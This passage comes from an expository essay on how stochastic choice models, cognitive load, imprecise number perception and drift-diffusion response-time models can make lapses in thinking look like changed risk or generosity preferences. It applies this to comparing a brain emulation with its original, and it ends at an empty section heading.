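Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, answer that nobody estimates risk aversion from a single offer. If the chance of winning $60 rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the point of indifference moves to r = 0.80. A person who refuses the first gamble and accepts the second must have an r between 0.19 and 0.80, and the likelihood has a single peak in that range. The second offer also separates the two people who looked identical above, since with λ = 1 the one with r = 0.4 would accept it 93% of the time and the one with r = 1.5 only 36%.

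They also simulated the Danish experiment 1,000 times with each model. When the simulated people followed the random utility model with r = 0.661, that model recovered the correct value, but the random parameter model returned 0.696. When they followed the random parameter model with an average of 0.752, that model was again correct, and the random utility model returned 0.676. Each model is accurate if it is true, so the gap between 0.66 and 0.75 in the real data does not show which estimate is biased. In both simulations the true model also fitted the choices better, by about 80 to 95 units of log-likelihood, a very large margin. With thousands of choices, a researcher can therefore often tell which of the two models is true, provided that one of them is.

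Conte and Hey are less convincing when they argue that the turning point is a real feature of cautious people's preferences, which the random utility model captures and the random parameter model misses. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, point out that multiplying the utility function by a number that depends on r leaves every preference the same but can move the turning point. This rescaling doesn't change the sure sum that a person finds as good as the gamble, because that sum is in dollars. It is $3.35 at r = 0.4 and $1.20 at r = 1.5, so the more cautious person likes the gamble less.

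Keffert and Schweizer nonetheless think that Apesteguia and Ballester ask too much. Suppose two gambles have the same chance of paying only $4. Otherwise, the safer one pays $10 and the riskier one pays $9 or $12 with equal probability. People with r above 4.91 prefer the safer gamble, and the preference is strongest at r = 6. An extremely cautious person cares almost only about the worst outcome, which is $4 either way, and so is nearly indifferent. If such a person chose between these gambles almost at random, that would show that the pair is a poor test of risk aversion, not that the model is flawed.

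Keffert and Schweizer propose a weaker requirement. They define a premium for each pair of options as the amount of money one would have to add to the worse option to make it as good as the better one. A model must predict that more cautious people choose the safer option more often only if the premium in favour of that option always grows with r. Some random utility models that fail the stronger requirement meet this one, but the softmax rule applied to expected utility does not. It still fails in the example with $5 and the $60 gamble, because the premium always grows with r when one option is a sure sum. Keffert and Schweizer suggest adding the random error to the premium, in dollars, so that the scale of the errors does not shrink as r rises.

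In separate fits for each person in the Danish data, a softmax model with the same precision for everyone compressed the estimates of risk aversion into a narrow range. When each person had their own precision, most estimates came close to those of the premium model and the random parameter model. This is a strong reason to estimate precision separately for an emulation and its original, even if the resulting numbers are hard to compare.

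Other evidence favours random preferences, at least for groups. In *Separating predicted randomness from residual behavior*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2020) calculated the largest share of 87 people's choices between lotteries that each model could account for. A fixed preference with no randomness accounted for 51%, a tremble model for 68%, the softmax rule for 74% and a model with random risk aversion for 78%. But they pooled the choices of all 87 people. Some of the apparent variation in preferences in pooled data arises because some people are more cautious than others, so these results are weak evidence that any one person's preferences fluctuate.

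### Fitting a fluctuating preference as if it were fixed

A person might both fluctuate and make errors. Bhatia and Loomes simulated people of this kind to see what happens when a researcher fits a model that allows only for errors. (They write utility as a power of money, x^α, where α is 1 − r.)

The simplest case is a choice between $5 for sure and an even chance of $10 or nothing, so a person with risk aversion r = 0 is indifferent. The person's r varies uniformly between −0.4 and 0.6, with a slightly cautious average of 0.1. The softmax precision is 1.

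- If r stayed at 0.1, the person would take the gamble 43% of the time.
- If r varied and the person made no errors, they would take it 40% of the time, because r is below zero on 40% of trials.
- With both, Bhatia and Loomes find that the person takes it 53% of the time.

A slightly cautious person therefore looks slightly fond of risk. Both sources of noise are symmetrical, but the utility function is not, so shifts toward risk-seeking raise the average rate of choosing the gamble more than equal shifts toward caution lower it. At r = −0.4, the gamble's advantage is 3.0 units of utility and the person takes it 95% of the time. At r = 0.6, its disadvantage is only 0.65 units and the person takes it 34% of the time.

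The bias does not always run in this direction. Bhatia and Loomes simulated choices over a larger set of gambles by people whose preferences varied, then fitted a model that allowed only for response error. Very cautious people appeared less cautious than they were, while people with an average r of 0, and some who were risk-seeking, appeared cautious. When only the treatment of probabilities varied, people who on average weighted probabilities correctly appeared to give too much weight to small ones. When the fitted model allowed for the variation in preferences, the estimates were close to the true values.

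They also show how this can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose a man takes the gamble 53% of the time and a woman takes it 47% of the time. If his preferences fluctuate and hers do not, his average r is about 0.1 and hers about 0.05, so he is more cautious, although a researcher would naturally conclude the opposite from their choices. The same doubt applies to experiments in which mental load or illness shifts a group's fitted risk aversion.

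Bhatia and Loomes present this as a warning and say the size of the effect in real comparisons is hard to judge. They recommend fitting a distribution of preferences along with the response error. They concede that researchers cannot yet tell from choices alone which form the noise takes. This problem is harder than the one in Conte and Hey's simulations, where one of two candidate models was always true.

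### An emulation whose preferences fluctuate more

Suppose the emulation's θ still averages 0.6, but its steadiness κ has dropped from 10 to 5. It now gives the $10 on 73% of trials.

A researcher who fits the random utility model to offers of a $10 gift will find that the emulation has the same θ as the original but half the precision, and will probably report impaired cognition. The random parameter model will give the same average preference, but half as steady. The tremble model will show slips rising from 12% to 27% if the original offer is the only one. It will fit a wider range of offers badly, because the emulation errs rarely on easy choices and often on close ones.

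In choices under risk, the same change could be reported as a change in motives. If the original's risk aversion, r, stayed at 0.1 and the emulation's varied as in the simulation by Bhatia and Loomes, the original would gamble 43% of the time and the emulation 53%. A softmax model with precision fixed at 1 would then estimate the emulation's r at just below zero, and a cautious person would seem to have become fond of risk.

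Even the correct model doesn't settle whether to call the emulation's motives altered. Most people would not say so of someone who gave the same amount on average. But with κ = 5, the emulation would rather the charity had less money (θ < 0) on about one trial in 20, compared with about one in 400 for the original. These figures depend on the tails of the logistic distribution, which is a convenient assumption, but any wider spread around the same average will produce some wishes that the original hardly ever had.

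Some extra questions before the scan would make it easier to find the right description. Choices between more and less money for the same recipient would show how often the person makes plain errors. Doubling both sums would also help. If the emulation still gave 73% of the time when choosing between a $20 gift and $8 to keep, that would suggest fluctuating generosity, since errors in the utilities should raise the rate to 88%. A rise would be harder to interpret, because larger sums may also make people concentrate more.

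How quickly the preference changes also matters. Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, Fullerton, contrasts models in which a person draws a new preference for each choice with models in which the person keeps one true preference for a whole block of trials and makes random errors around it. At an offer of exactly $6 to keep, a person whose θ changes on every trial will give the same answer twice about half the time. If θ changes only between sessions and the person makes no errors, two answers will always agree within a session but only half the time across sessions. A single session with the person would miss these slow changes, and an emulation tested over several weeks could then wrongly seem less steady than the person.

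## How impaired cognition can look like a changed preference

Simulations by Bhatia and Loomes showed that fluctuating preferences can bias an estimate of risk aversion. Mistakes can bias it too, even if the person's preferences never change. If a set of questions leaves more room for mistakes in one direction than in the other, a careless person will look more or less cautious than they are. And someone who grasps amounts of money only roughly may do well to be wary of large sums, which looks like risk aversion. An emulation with the same preferences as the person could therefore get a different preference parameter because it thought less clearly.

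### Mistakes on a lopsided list

Many economists measure attitudes to risk with a multiple price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between a safer and a riskier gamble. The riskier gamble improves from row to row, so a consistent person chooses the safer one in the first few rows and the riskier one in all the rest. The number of safe choices is the measure of risk aversion.

Suppose a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices on a ten-row list. Another person has the same preferences but tosses a coin to answer a fifth of the rows. Half the tosses give the wrong choice, so this person errs on 10% of rows. They make 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 = 4.2 safe choices on average, which looks like slight risk aversion. On a list where a risk-neutral person makes six safe choices, they make 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.8 on average, which looks like slight risk seeking.

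Someone who chooses at random on every row of a ten-row list makes five safe choices on average. Mistakes move the average number of safe choices towards five, so the design of the list determines whether careless people look risk-averse or risk-seeking.

Several experiments, including studies of German adults, Chilean high-school graduates and trainee truckers, had found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) tested this claim in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability*. They suspected that the earlier studies had mostly used lists on which mistakes look like caution.

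In the 2013 working-paper version, Andersson and colleagues describe two internet experiments with a random sample of Danish adults. In 2008, 2,334 people completed the first list, which paired a safer gamble with equal chances of 30 or 50 kroner against a riskier one with equal chances of 5 kroner or a prize that rose from 60 to 220 kroner down the list. In 2009, 1,396 of them completed a second list, with a safer gamble of 25 or 45 kroner and a riskier one of 5 kroner or a prize that rose from 40 to 215. A risk-neutral person makes two safe choices on the first list and five on the second. A consistent person with r = 0.25, the average estimate in the paper, makes three safe choices on the first list and six on the second.

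| Rows answered by coin toss | Safe choices, first list | Safe choices, second list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.5 |
| All | 5 | 5 |

*Average number of safe choices by a person with r = 0.25.*

A researcher who took five safe choices at face value would put r between about 0.44 and 0.53 on the first list, but between 0 and about 0.16 on the second.

The participants also had ten minutes to solve up to 20 puzzles, each a pattern of symbols with a piece missing. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices on the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more on the second (0.11). The same reversal appeared among the 905 people with usable answers to both lists (−0.12 and 0.08). These correlations are all small, but chance is unlikely to explain any of them. If people who solved more puzzles were simply more willing to take risks, the correlation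 would have had the same sign on both lists.

### Letting the noise differ between people

Andersson and colleagues then combined the two lists and fitted a random utility model with constant relative risk aversion. To keep the size of errors comparable across gambles, they divided each difference in utility by the gap between the highest and lowest utilities among the prizes on offer. They first let risk aversion vary with cognitive ability but assumed the same noise for everyone. Each extra puzzle solved was associated with an r that was 0.008 lower. When they also let noise vary with cognitive ability, that figure shrank to 0.004 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Each extra puzzle was now associated with a noise parameter that was 0.009 lower, compared with a typical value of about 0.23, so ten more puzzles would go with roughly 40% less noise.

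The opposite correlations are stronger evidence than this second result. The initial figure of 0.008 was only marginally significant, so combining the lists had already removed most of the relation. The standard error of the final estimate was as large as the estimate, so we cannot rule out a difference in r of about 0.1 between people whose scores differ by ten puzzles.

Assuming equal noise can also hide a real difference. In the first fit, age had no significant relation to risk aversion. In the second, older people chose more noisily but were less averse to risk, and their mistakes had hidden this. In both fits, people who scored higher on agreeableness or openness in a personality test had higher estimates of r, so a model that allows noise to vary does not attribute every difference between people to noise.

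These results add to the case for estimating noise separately for an emulation and its original. The choice lists should also be balanced, so that mistakes push the estimated preference up in some lists and down in others. Balance alone would not be enough, because mistakes cancel out only for people whose preferences put them near the middle of the combined lists.

### Choosing under mental load

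The Danish comparison was between people who differ in many ways besides how carefully they answer. Experiments on mental load can compare people with themselves. In *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018) had participants make choices with and without an n-back task, which requires them to follow a stream of items and respond whenever the current one matches the one n steps earlier, so they must keep updating what they hold in memory.

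Olschewski and colleagues ran three experiments, on choices under risk, choices between earlier and later rewards, and strategic interaction between people. Their model could attribute a change in choices to a change in preference or consistency. They estimated it with a hierarchical Bayesian method, which fits each participant's parameters together with the spread of those parameters across the group. In all three experiments, cognitive load mainly made choices less consistent and had much less effect on preferences, both for individuals and for the group.

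Time pressure produces a similar result. In the first of two experiments in Olschewski and Rieskamp's *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, 43 current and former students chose between the two gambles in each of 120 pairs twice, once with 30 seconds per choice and once with two seconds. Two seconds is very little time, since people in a pretest took a median of 1.8 seconds just to say which of two certain sums was larger.

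Olschewski and Rieskamp modelled the utility of a gamble as its average payoff plus a weight times the standard deviation of its payoffs. A negative weight means aversion to risk. In the model, time pressure could change each person's weight, consistency of choice, or both. The model also allowed some participants to use a simpler rule instead, such as comparing only the worst outcome of each gamble.

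Across the two experiments, participants chose the riskier gamble more often under time pressure, which could look like a stronger preference for risk. In the fitted model, lower consistency accounted for most of the change, and there was no systematic shift in risk preference. Slightly more participants used a simple rule under pressure, but participants overall did not systematically move towards gambles that were easier to work out.

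Olschewski and Rieskamp show how less consistent choices can look like a greater willingness to take risks. People who choose the riskier of two similar gambles 40% of the time seem averse to risk. If mistakes made under time pressure raise that rate to 45%, they seem less averse, although the rate has only moved closer to the 50% expected from random choice. If they had started at 60%, the same kind of mistakes would have made them seem more cautious. This may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies of gains. Most found that time pressure makes people bolder, but at least one found that it makes them more cautious and others found no shift.

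### Studies that do find shifts

Other load experiments suggest a change in preference. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people to remember seven digits while choosing, Deck and Jahedi used eight digits, and Gerhardt and colleagues used a pattern of dots. In all three studies, people were more cautious under load, most clearly when one option was a sure sum. When Benjamin's and Gerhardt's participants chose between two gambles, the effect was too small to be significant. Blaywais and Rosenboim also used eight digits, but they had people price gambles as well as choose between them, and found that people were less cautious under load.

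Lower precision could produce some of these results, depending on how often people gambled without load. In the softmax rule, a fall in precision moves the choice rate for any single offer towards 50% but never past it. So if people who took a particular gamble 40% of the time took it only 30% of the time under load, something other than precision must have changed. Averages over many offers are less informative, because the rates rise for some offers and fall for others, by different amounts.

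A sure sum also needs no calculation. Someone busy remembering eight digits may take it to save effort, which would explain why the effect is clearer when a sure sum is available. Andersson and colleagues suggest that people with low cognitive ability may do the same. Saving effort is neither random error nor a dislike of risk, but in a model with only those two parts it will probably show up as a rise in risk aversion.

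A similar doubt arises for generosity. Strombach et al. (2016) studied social discounting, the decline in people's generosity as recipients become more socially distant. Under high cognitive load, men distinguished less between close and distant recipients, while women hardly changed. The researchers suggest that load led men to simplify the decision by ignoring social distance. An emulation that did the same might treat a friend and a stranger alike even if it still cared more about the friend. A fitted model with a weight for each recipient would make this look like a change of motives.

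### Fatigue

Fatigue can make individual preferences less stable without shifting the average. Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, tested students in Singapore before and after 60 to 90 minutes of a demanding n-back task. A control group watched nature programmes or cartoons instead. The final sample had 47 participants in the fatigue group and 25 controls. In both tests, participants made 165 choices about gains and 200 about losses, each between a sure sum and a gamble.

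The researchers measured risk preference as a premium, calculated by dividing the gamble's average payoff at the indifference point by the sure sum and subtracting 1. A premium of 0.3 means the gamble had to be worth 30% more than the sure sum. For gains, the average premium fell by 0.12 in the control group and 0.25 in the tired group, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the standard deviation of these changes was 0.21 among controls and 0.72 among tired participants.

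Mullette-Gillman and colleagues conclude that fatigue destabilises preferences. Fatigue may have shifted people's preferences in different directions, or it may have made everyone's answers less consistent and so their measured premiums less accurate. The method is sensitive to stray answers because it uses the first point at which the rate of gambling crosses 50%, and a few careless choices can move that point a long way. The evidence is also limited because the premium for gains could be calculated for only 14 controls and 30 tired participants, and the researchers recruited most of the tired group after random assignment had ended.

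For an emulation, the spread across a group matters more than the average, because an unchanged average would not reassure someone whose own copy might have moved by 0.7 in either direction.

### When imprecise amounts produce caution

The mistakes discussed so far come from outside the preference, but in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) mistakes produce the preference. When people judge quantities such as the number of dots in a cloud, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number, so 10 and 11 dots are about as hard to tell apart as 100 and 110. Khaw and colleagues propose that people use the same rough sense of size to weigh sums of money, even when they read the exact figures. On their account, people can tell $20 from $22 by exact rules, but they use the rough sense to judge whether a 58% chance of one sum is worth more than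 another sum for certain.

Suppose the choice is between a sure sum C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. The model has three steps:

- The person's mind represents each sum by its logarithm plus a random error. The error has standard deviation ν, so a larger ν means less precise perception.
- The person estimates each sum from this representation and from a sense of what sums are usual. If the logarithms of the usual sums have standard deviation σ, the best estimate gives the representation a weight of β = σ²/(σ² + ν²). When perception is perfect, β is 1. As perception gets noisier, β falls and the estimate moves closer to a typical sum.
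- The person takes the gamble if p times the estimate of X exceeds the estimate of C.

The resulting probability of taking the gamble is

P(gamble) = Φ((ln(X/C) − (1/β) ln(1/p)) / (√2 ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The person takes the gamble more often than not when X/C exceeds p^(−1/β). With p = 0.58, this ratio is 1.72 at β = 1, which is exactly the point at which the gamble pays as much on average as the sure sum. At β = 0.8, the ratio is 1.98.

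For example, a 58% chance of $20 is worth $11.60 on average, clearly better than a sure $10. A person with β = 0.8 typically perceives the $20 as only 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as large as the $10. Since 0.58 × 1.74 is about 1.01, the gamble looks almost exactly as good as the sure $10. The person cares only about the average payoff and is making the best decisions they can, given how imprecisely they perceive the sums.

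An economist would fit a risk-aversion parameter to these choices. Under constant relative risk aversion, the indifference point for the same gamble is X/C = p^(−1/(1−r)). This is the same formula with 1 − r in place of β, so the economist would conclude that r = 1 − β. The next table shows how the results change with ν for a person with no risk aversion, when σ is 0.4 and the sure sum is $10.

| Imprecision ν | β | Apparent r | Indifference point | Takes 58% chance of $15 | Takes 58% chance of $20 | Takes 58% chance of $30 |
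|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | $17.24 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | $17.84 | 11% | 79% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | $19.76 | 17% | 52% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.36 | $23.42 | 15% | 35% | 72% |

Here, unlike in the softmax rule, a single cause both flattens the choice curve and moves the indifference point. The rate for the $20 gamble crosses 50%.

### Evidence for imprecise perception

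Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia students several hundred choices each between a sure sum, ranging from $5.55 to $31.40, and a gamble with a 0.58 probability of paying one to four times as much. They avoided round numbers so that the students would not treat the choices as arithmetic problems, and presented the offers in random order.

If the model is right, only the ratio of the two sums, X/C, should matter, so the curves for the six sure sums should coincide when plotted against it. They nearly did, though the curve for $31.40 was somewhat out of line. A single curve scored better than six separate ones on a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. Students whose choices were more random also tended to be more averse to risk, as expected if both have a single source.

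Supporters of standard models can explain the second finding, because the softmax rule also makes more cautious people look noisier when everyone has the same λ, as in the examples from Apesteguia and Ballester. But the rule fits the first finding poorly. With r = 0.2, the choice curve should be about four times as steep for a sure sum of $31.40 as for $5.55, and the curves were mostly similar. A random parameter model with constant relative risk aversion does better because, like imprecise perception, it depends only on the ratio of the sums. The students' choices are therefore stronger evidence against the usual softmax model than for imprecise perception.

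More direct evidence comes from experiments that measure or change the imprecision:

- Garcia and colleagues, who replicated the study, tested people separately on judging which of two quantities was larger. Those with a less precise sense of number chose more randomly between gambles and were more averse to risk.
- Gerhardt's finding that load increases caution fits the model if load makes the representation of the sums less precise.
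- Frydman and Jin found that people choose less randomly between gambles when the sums on offer cover a narrower range. They also found that people are slower and make more mistakes in judging whether a number near 65 is above or below 65 when the numbers come from a wider range.
- Woodford points to a parallel in the brain. Padoa-Schioppa recorded cells in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques that fire faster when a monkey is offered more juice. When the session included larger offers, the cells responded less to the same amount, as if the brain were fitting a wider range of values into a fixed range of signals.

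Studies of the brain also support the first step of the model. Electrical signals on the scalp are more alike for the numerals 3 and 4 than for 3 and 5, and some patients whose brain injuries prevent them from doing simple arithmetic can still make fairly accurate approximate judgements. These findings show that the brain represents numbers approximately, but not that this representation determines choices between gambles.

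### Complexity

If caution comes from imprecise thinking, making a gamble harder to understand should change a person's apparent attitude to risk. Enke and Graeber tested this by asking people what sure sum they considered as good as a given chance of a prize. People typically value small chances at more than their average payoff and large chances at less. Economists usually treat this pattern as a preference, but Enke and Graeber explain it as uncertainty about what the probability is worth, which draws estimates towards a middling value such as 50%.

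An experiment Woodford describes presented some of the chances as compound lotteries, in which the person has to work out the overall probability from more than one stage. The added complexity moved valuations further from the average payoff in the usual direction, so people looked more risk-seeking when the chance was small and more risk-averse when it was large.

This is some evidence against the view that the pattern is a stable taste, because the prize and the overall probability were the same. But a person could also dislike a lottery because it is compound. The experiment shows that apparent risk preferences depend on how hard the problem is. It doesn't show how much of the pattern for simple gambles is due to difficulty.

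The form of the question may also matter. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) applies a later version of the model to gambles of different sizes. This version implies that risk attitudes should depend more on the size of the stakes when people price a gamble than when they choose between two options. If an original chose between gambles and its emulation priced the same gambles, the emulation could therefore seem to have different preferences.

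### Why load often leaves preferences alone

The theory of imprecise perception seems to conflict with the evidence on load and cognitive ability. If noisier perception causes caution, then load, fatigue and low ability should all make people more cautious. But Olschewski and colleagues found that load mostly affected consistency, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found no average shift under fatigue, and the older Danes made noisier choices and were less averse to risk.

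The noise in those studies may arise at a different stage, when people compare values. Woodford accepts that people may also make errors there, and such errors need not create caution. Another explanation follows from the model's formula. The person takes the gamble when the represented logarithm of X exceeds that of C by a threshold, (1/β) ln(1/p). Noise moves the indifference point only if the person raises this threshold to allow for it. Someone whose noise suddenly increases but who keeps the old threshold will have a flatter choice curve around the same indifference point. People may not have time to adjust during a few minutes of remembering digits, whereas someone who has always perceived numbers roughly has had a lifetime to do so. No experiment described here tests this explanation, and it does not account for Gerhardt's result.

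### An emulation with a poorer sense of number

The same reasoning applies to generosity. Suppose a person values a dollar for the charity at 60 cents and chooses between giving it $10 and keeping some money. If θ takes the place of p, the indifference point is 10 × θ^(1/β) dollars. This is $6 with perfect perception, $5.81 with β = 0.94, and $5.28 with β = 0.8. If an emulation's only fault were that ν had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, and it had adjusted to this, it would seem to value a dollar for the charity at 53 cents, compared with 58 cents for the original. It would also choose more randomly. A researcher would report both altered motives and impaired cognition, although the emulation's θ was still 0.6.

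Doubling both sums would not distinguish imprecise perception from fluctuating generosity. The emulation's choice rate would stay the same with imprecise perception, which depends on the ratio of the sums, and with fluctuating generosity. Comparing the emulation's sense of number with the original's would be more useful. Under the model, someone with ν = 0.1 can tell 22 dots from 20 about 75% of the time, and someone with ν = 0.2 about 63% of the time. If the original had done such a test before the scan, a researcher could estimate how much the loss of precision should change the indifference point. A larger change would suggest that the emulation's motives had changed as well.

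The comparison between an emulation and its original depends on when it is made. A new emulation would presumably inherit the original's threshold. If its perception were noisier, it would at first choose more randomly around the original's indifference point. Its apparent generosity would fall only later, as it learned to allow for the noise.

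## What response times add

The models so far use only which option a person picked. Most laboratories also record how long the person took, which can help explain a fall in precision. An emulation that gives to the charity 73% of the time, where the original gave 88% of the time, may have a weaker sense of which option is better, or it may just answer sooner. These two faults produce the same choices but different response times.

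### The drift-diffusion model

The most widely used model of choices and their timing is the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978. It assumes that a person with two options gathers noisy evidence about which is better and answers once the evidence is strong enough. The balance of evidence, x, starts at 0 and changes from moment to moment:

dx = v dt + s dW.

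The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up in favour of option A, and it is negative if the evidence favours B. The last term is random noise of size s. The person chooses A when x reaches a boundary at a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a larger a and so waits for more evidence. The observed response time is the time x takes to reach a boundary plus a non-decision time. According to *Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry* (2013), the non-decision time covers perceiving the options and starting and completing the movement that gives the answer.

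When the choice depends on what the person wants, researchers often assume, as *ResponseRank* (2025) describes, that the drift is proportional to the difference in utility:

v = k × (U(A) − U(B)).

The new parameter k is the amount of evidence that one unit of utility difference supplies per second. The model then gives the probability of choosing A and the mean decision time, before adding non-decision time:

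P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²).

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When the options are equally good, v is 0 and the mean decision time is a²/s².

The first formula is the softmax rule with a precision of λ = 2ka/s². A researcher who ignores response times therefore has a logit model, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out. The precision falls if evidence accumulates more slowly, if the person becomes less cautious or if the noise grows.

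Suppose s = 1 and a person with θ = 0.6 chooses between $10 for the charity and $5 to keep, a utility difference of 1. The table also shows their response times when the amount to keep is $6 (a difference of 0) or $4 (a difference of 2).

| Case | Gives $10 over keeping $5 | Mean time, difference 0 | Mean time, difference 1 | Mean time, difference 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, a = 1 | 88% | 1.00 s | 0.76 s | 0.48 s |
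| k = 0.5, a = 1 | 73% | 1.00 s | 0.92 s | 0.76 s |
| k = 1, a = 0.5 | 73% | 0.25 s | 0.23 s | 0.19 s |

The second and third cases have the same precision and would make the same choices on every offer. But the person takes slightly longer than before when the evidence is weaker, and less than a third as long when they are less cautious. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues, 2020) recommends decision models because a person who trades accuracy for speed can seem less able than they are.

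Olschewski and Rieskamp gave some participants only two seconds per choice, and those participants chose less consistently. Such a tight limit would lower a but could leave k unchanged, so the inconsistency need not mean that they judged the gambles less well. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that a process built on the diffusion model can approximately generate their softmax rule, in which precision depends on the time allowed.

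Response times also give information when choices do not. With k = 1 and a = 1, a person picks the better option more than 99.9% of the time whether the difference in utility is 4 or 8, but takes 0.25 seconds when the difference is 4 and 0.13 seconds when it is 8.

### Slow mistakes and other departures from the simple model

In the simple model, a person takes the same time on average whichever option they choose. In practice, mistakes are sometimes faster than correct answers and sometimes slower. The full model allows for this by letting the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from trial to trial.

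Fluctuating preferences would make the drift vary from trial to trial. Suppose a person feels generous enough on half the trials to have a drift of 2 towards giving, and has a drift of 0 on the other half. With a = 1 and s = 1, they give 74% of the time. Choices to keep take 0.98 seconds on average, against 0.66 for choices to give, because nearly all the choices to keep come from the trials with zero drift, when the person is torn and slow. A person with a steady drift and the same rate of giving would take equally long on average over both. Comparing the two times is another way to test whether an emulation's generosity fluctuates, though estimates of trial-to-trial variation are often unreliable.

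The boundaries may also move during a trial. Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016) calculated in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making* that the best strategy for value-based choices is to lower the boundaries over time, settling for less evidence. If boundaries do fall, a fit that assumes they are constant could give misleading estimates.

A recent dispute shows that a misspecified model can make people's caution seem to change. In a 2020 experiment, participants had 750 milliseconds to choose between two bundles of images, each image worth between 10 and 80 euro cents. A diffusion model fitted to their answers suggested that they lowered their boundaries when the choice was hard. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* re-examines this finding and attributes it to misspecification in the fitted models. A similar mistake could make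 an emulation seem more or less careful than its original.

### Fixing the scale

If v, a and s all double, neither formula changes. Evidence has no natural unit, so only the ratios k/s and a/s can be estimated from choices and response times. Researchers therefore fix one parameter, usually by setting s to 1, which *CogFormer* (2026) calls "a standard identifiability constraint".

Fixing a parameter does no harm when a researcher describes one person. But van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, warn that it can mislead anyone who compares people, because it assumes the parameter is the same for everyone. Suppose an emulation matches its original except that its moment-to-moment noise has doubled, from s = 1 to s = 2. It now picks the better option 62% of the time, in 0.24 seconds. In a fit with s fixed at 1,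 the estimates of k and a will both be halved, so the emulation will seem to gather weaker evidence and to be less cautious. If it also doubled its boundary to make up for the noise, the fit will show a lower k and no change in caution.

Van Maanen and Miletić show the problem in their own data. Participants had completed a simple choice task and, separately, a task that measured how precisely they could reproduce an interval of time. The choice model was the linear ballistic accumulator, which is related to the diffusion model. In the linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each answer rises at a constant speed within a trial, though that speed varies between trials, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen.

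- When the researchers fixed the spread of speeds for the correct answer, people with poorer timing had lower thresholds, as if they were less cautious.
- When they fixed the threshold, people with poorer timing gathered evidence for the wrong answer faster, as if they were worse at ignoring irrelevant information.

Both versions fit the data equally well, so goodness of fit cannot show which parameter to fix. The two findings are compatible because each is about a ratio. Poorer timers had lower thresholds relative to the spread of speeds, and they accumulated evidence for the wrong answer faster relative to their thresholds. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend stating the units of each parameter to make this clear.

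They also suggest fitting everyone together and fixing only the group's average noise, so that individuals can differ around it. That is more realistic, but one person's choices and times still determine only ratios of the parameters, so any estimate of that person's noise would depend on the pattern assumed for the group. A researcher also couldn't learn such a pattern from just an emulation and its original. The researcher could instead fix s for the original only and assume that copying left one other parameter, such as a, unchanged. That would make it possible to estimate the emulation's noise, but not to test the assumption from the emulation's answers.

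### Weaker wanting or poorer evaluation

Response times can show that an emulation's precision fell because its drift fell, but not why the drift fell. The drift formula multiplies k by a difference in utility, so halving every weight in the utility function changes choices and response times exactly as halving k does. *The drift diffusion model as the choice rule*, which fitted the model to patients with frontal damage, accordingly compares the drift parameters to softmax precision.

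An experiment with fourteen rats shows that drift can fall when the reward has not changed. In *Visual Salience Controls the Speed of Evidence Accumulation*, Palmer, Chavez Lopez and Laubach (2026) trained the rats to choose between a bright and a dim light, one of which gave more sucrose. They then replaced one light with another of intermediate brightness that gave the same amount of sucrose as the one it replaced. The rats still preferred the light that gave more sucrose, but less strongly. The fitted drift fell and the boundaries did not change. A researcher who knew only the choices and response times might have concluded that the rats cared less about the sucrose.

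A perceptual control task can help rule out a general fault. The person judges something with a right answer, such as which of two clouds has more dots, and the researcher fits the same model.

- If the emulation's drifts are 0.5 and 1, a general fault such as extra noise would explain both. A loss of interest in money alone would not have affected the dots.
- If they are 0.5 and 2, the fault affects only choices about value.

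Taking the ratio of the two drifts also removes the problem of the fixed scale, provided that the noise, s, is the same in both tasks. Doubling s halves both fitted drifts and leaves their ratio unchanged.

The first pattern does not rule out altered motives, since an emulation that had stopped caring about anything might not try hard at the dots either. The second does not prove that motives changed, because the brain may use different machinery for the two tasks. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus*, a brain-stimulation study, argues that one frontal region has a role specific to perceptual decisions. In its perceptual task, participants' accuracy depended on the perceptual evidence and not measurably on the value of the options. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* argues that the hippocampus, a structure needed for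 memory, has a role in value-based decisions but not in perceptual ones. Diffusion models described the choices and response times of 30 healthy people well, both when they judged colours and when they chose by value. The researchers then gave similar tasks to amnesic patients with damage around the hippocampus. Someone who cannot call to mind what an option is like may evaluate it poorly, yet want it as much as ever and still judge colours normally.

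A control task inside the domain of value would be more informative. A weaker effect of the charity's dollars alone, for instance, would change the ratio between the two weights, which general noise does not change. *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* reports a selective change of this kind. Older adults chose between everyday activities, and in the fitted model several dimensions of value could affect both drift and caution. Apathy was associated with giving too much weight to effort, which is different from being less sensitive to every dimension.

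### Preferences without an assumed shape of noise

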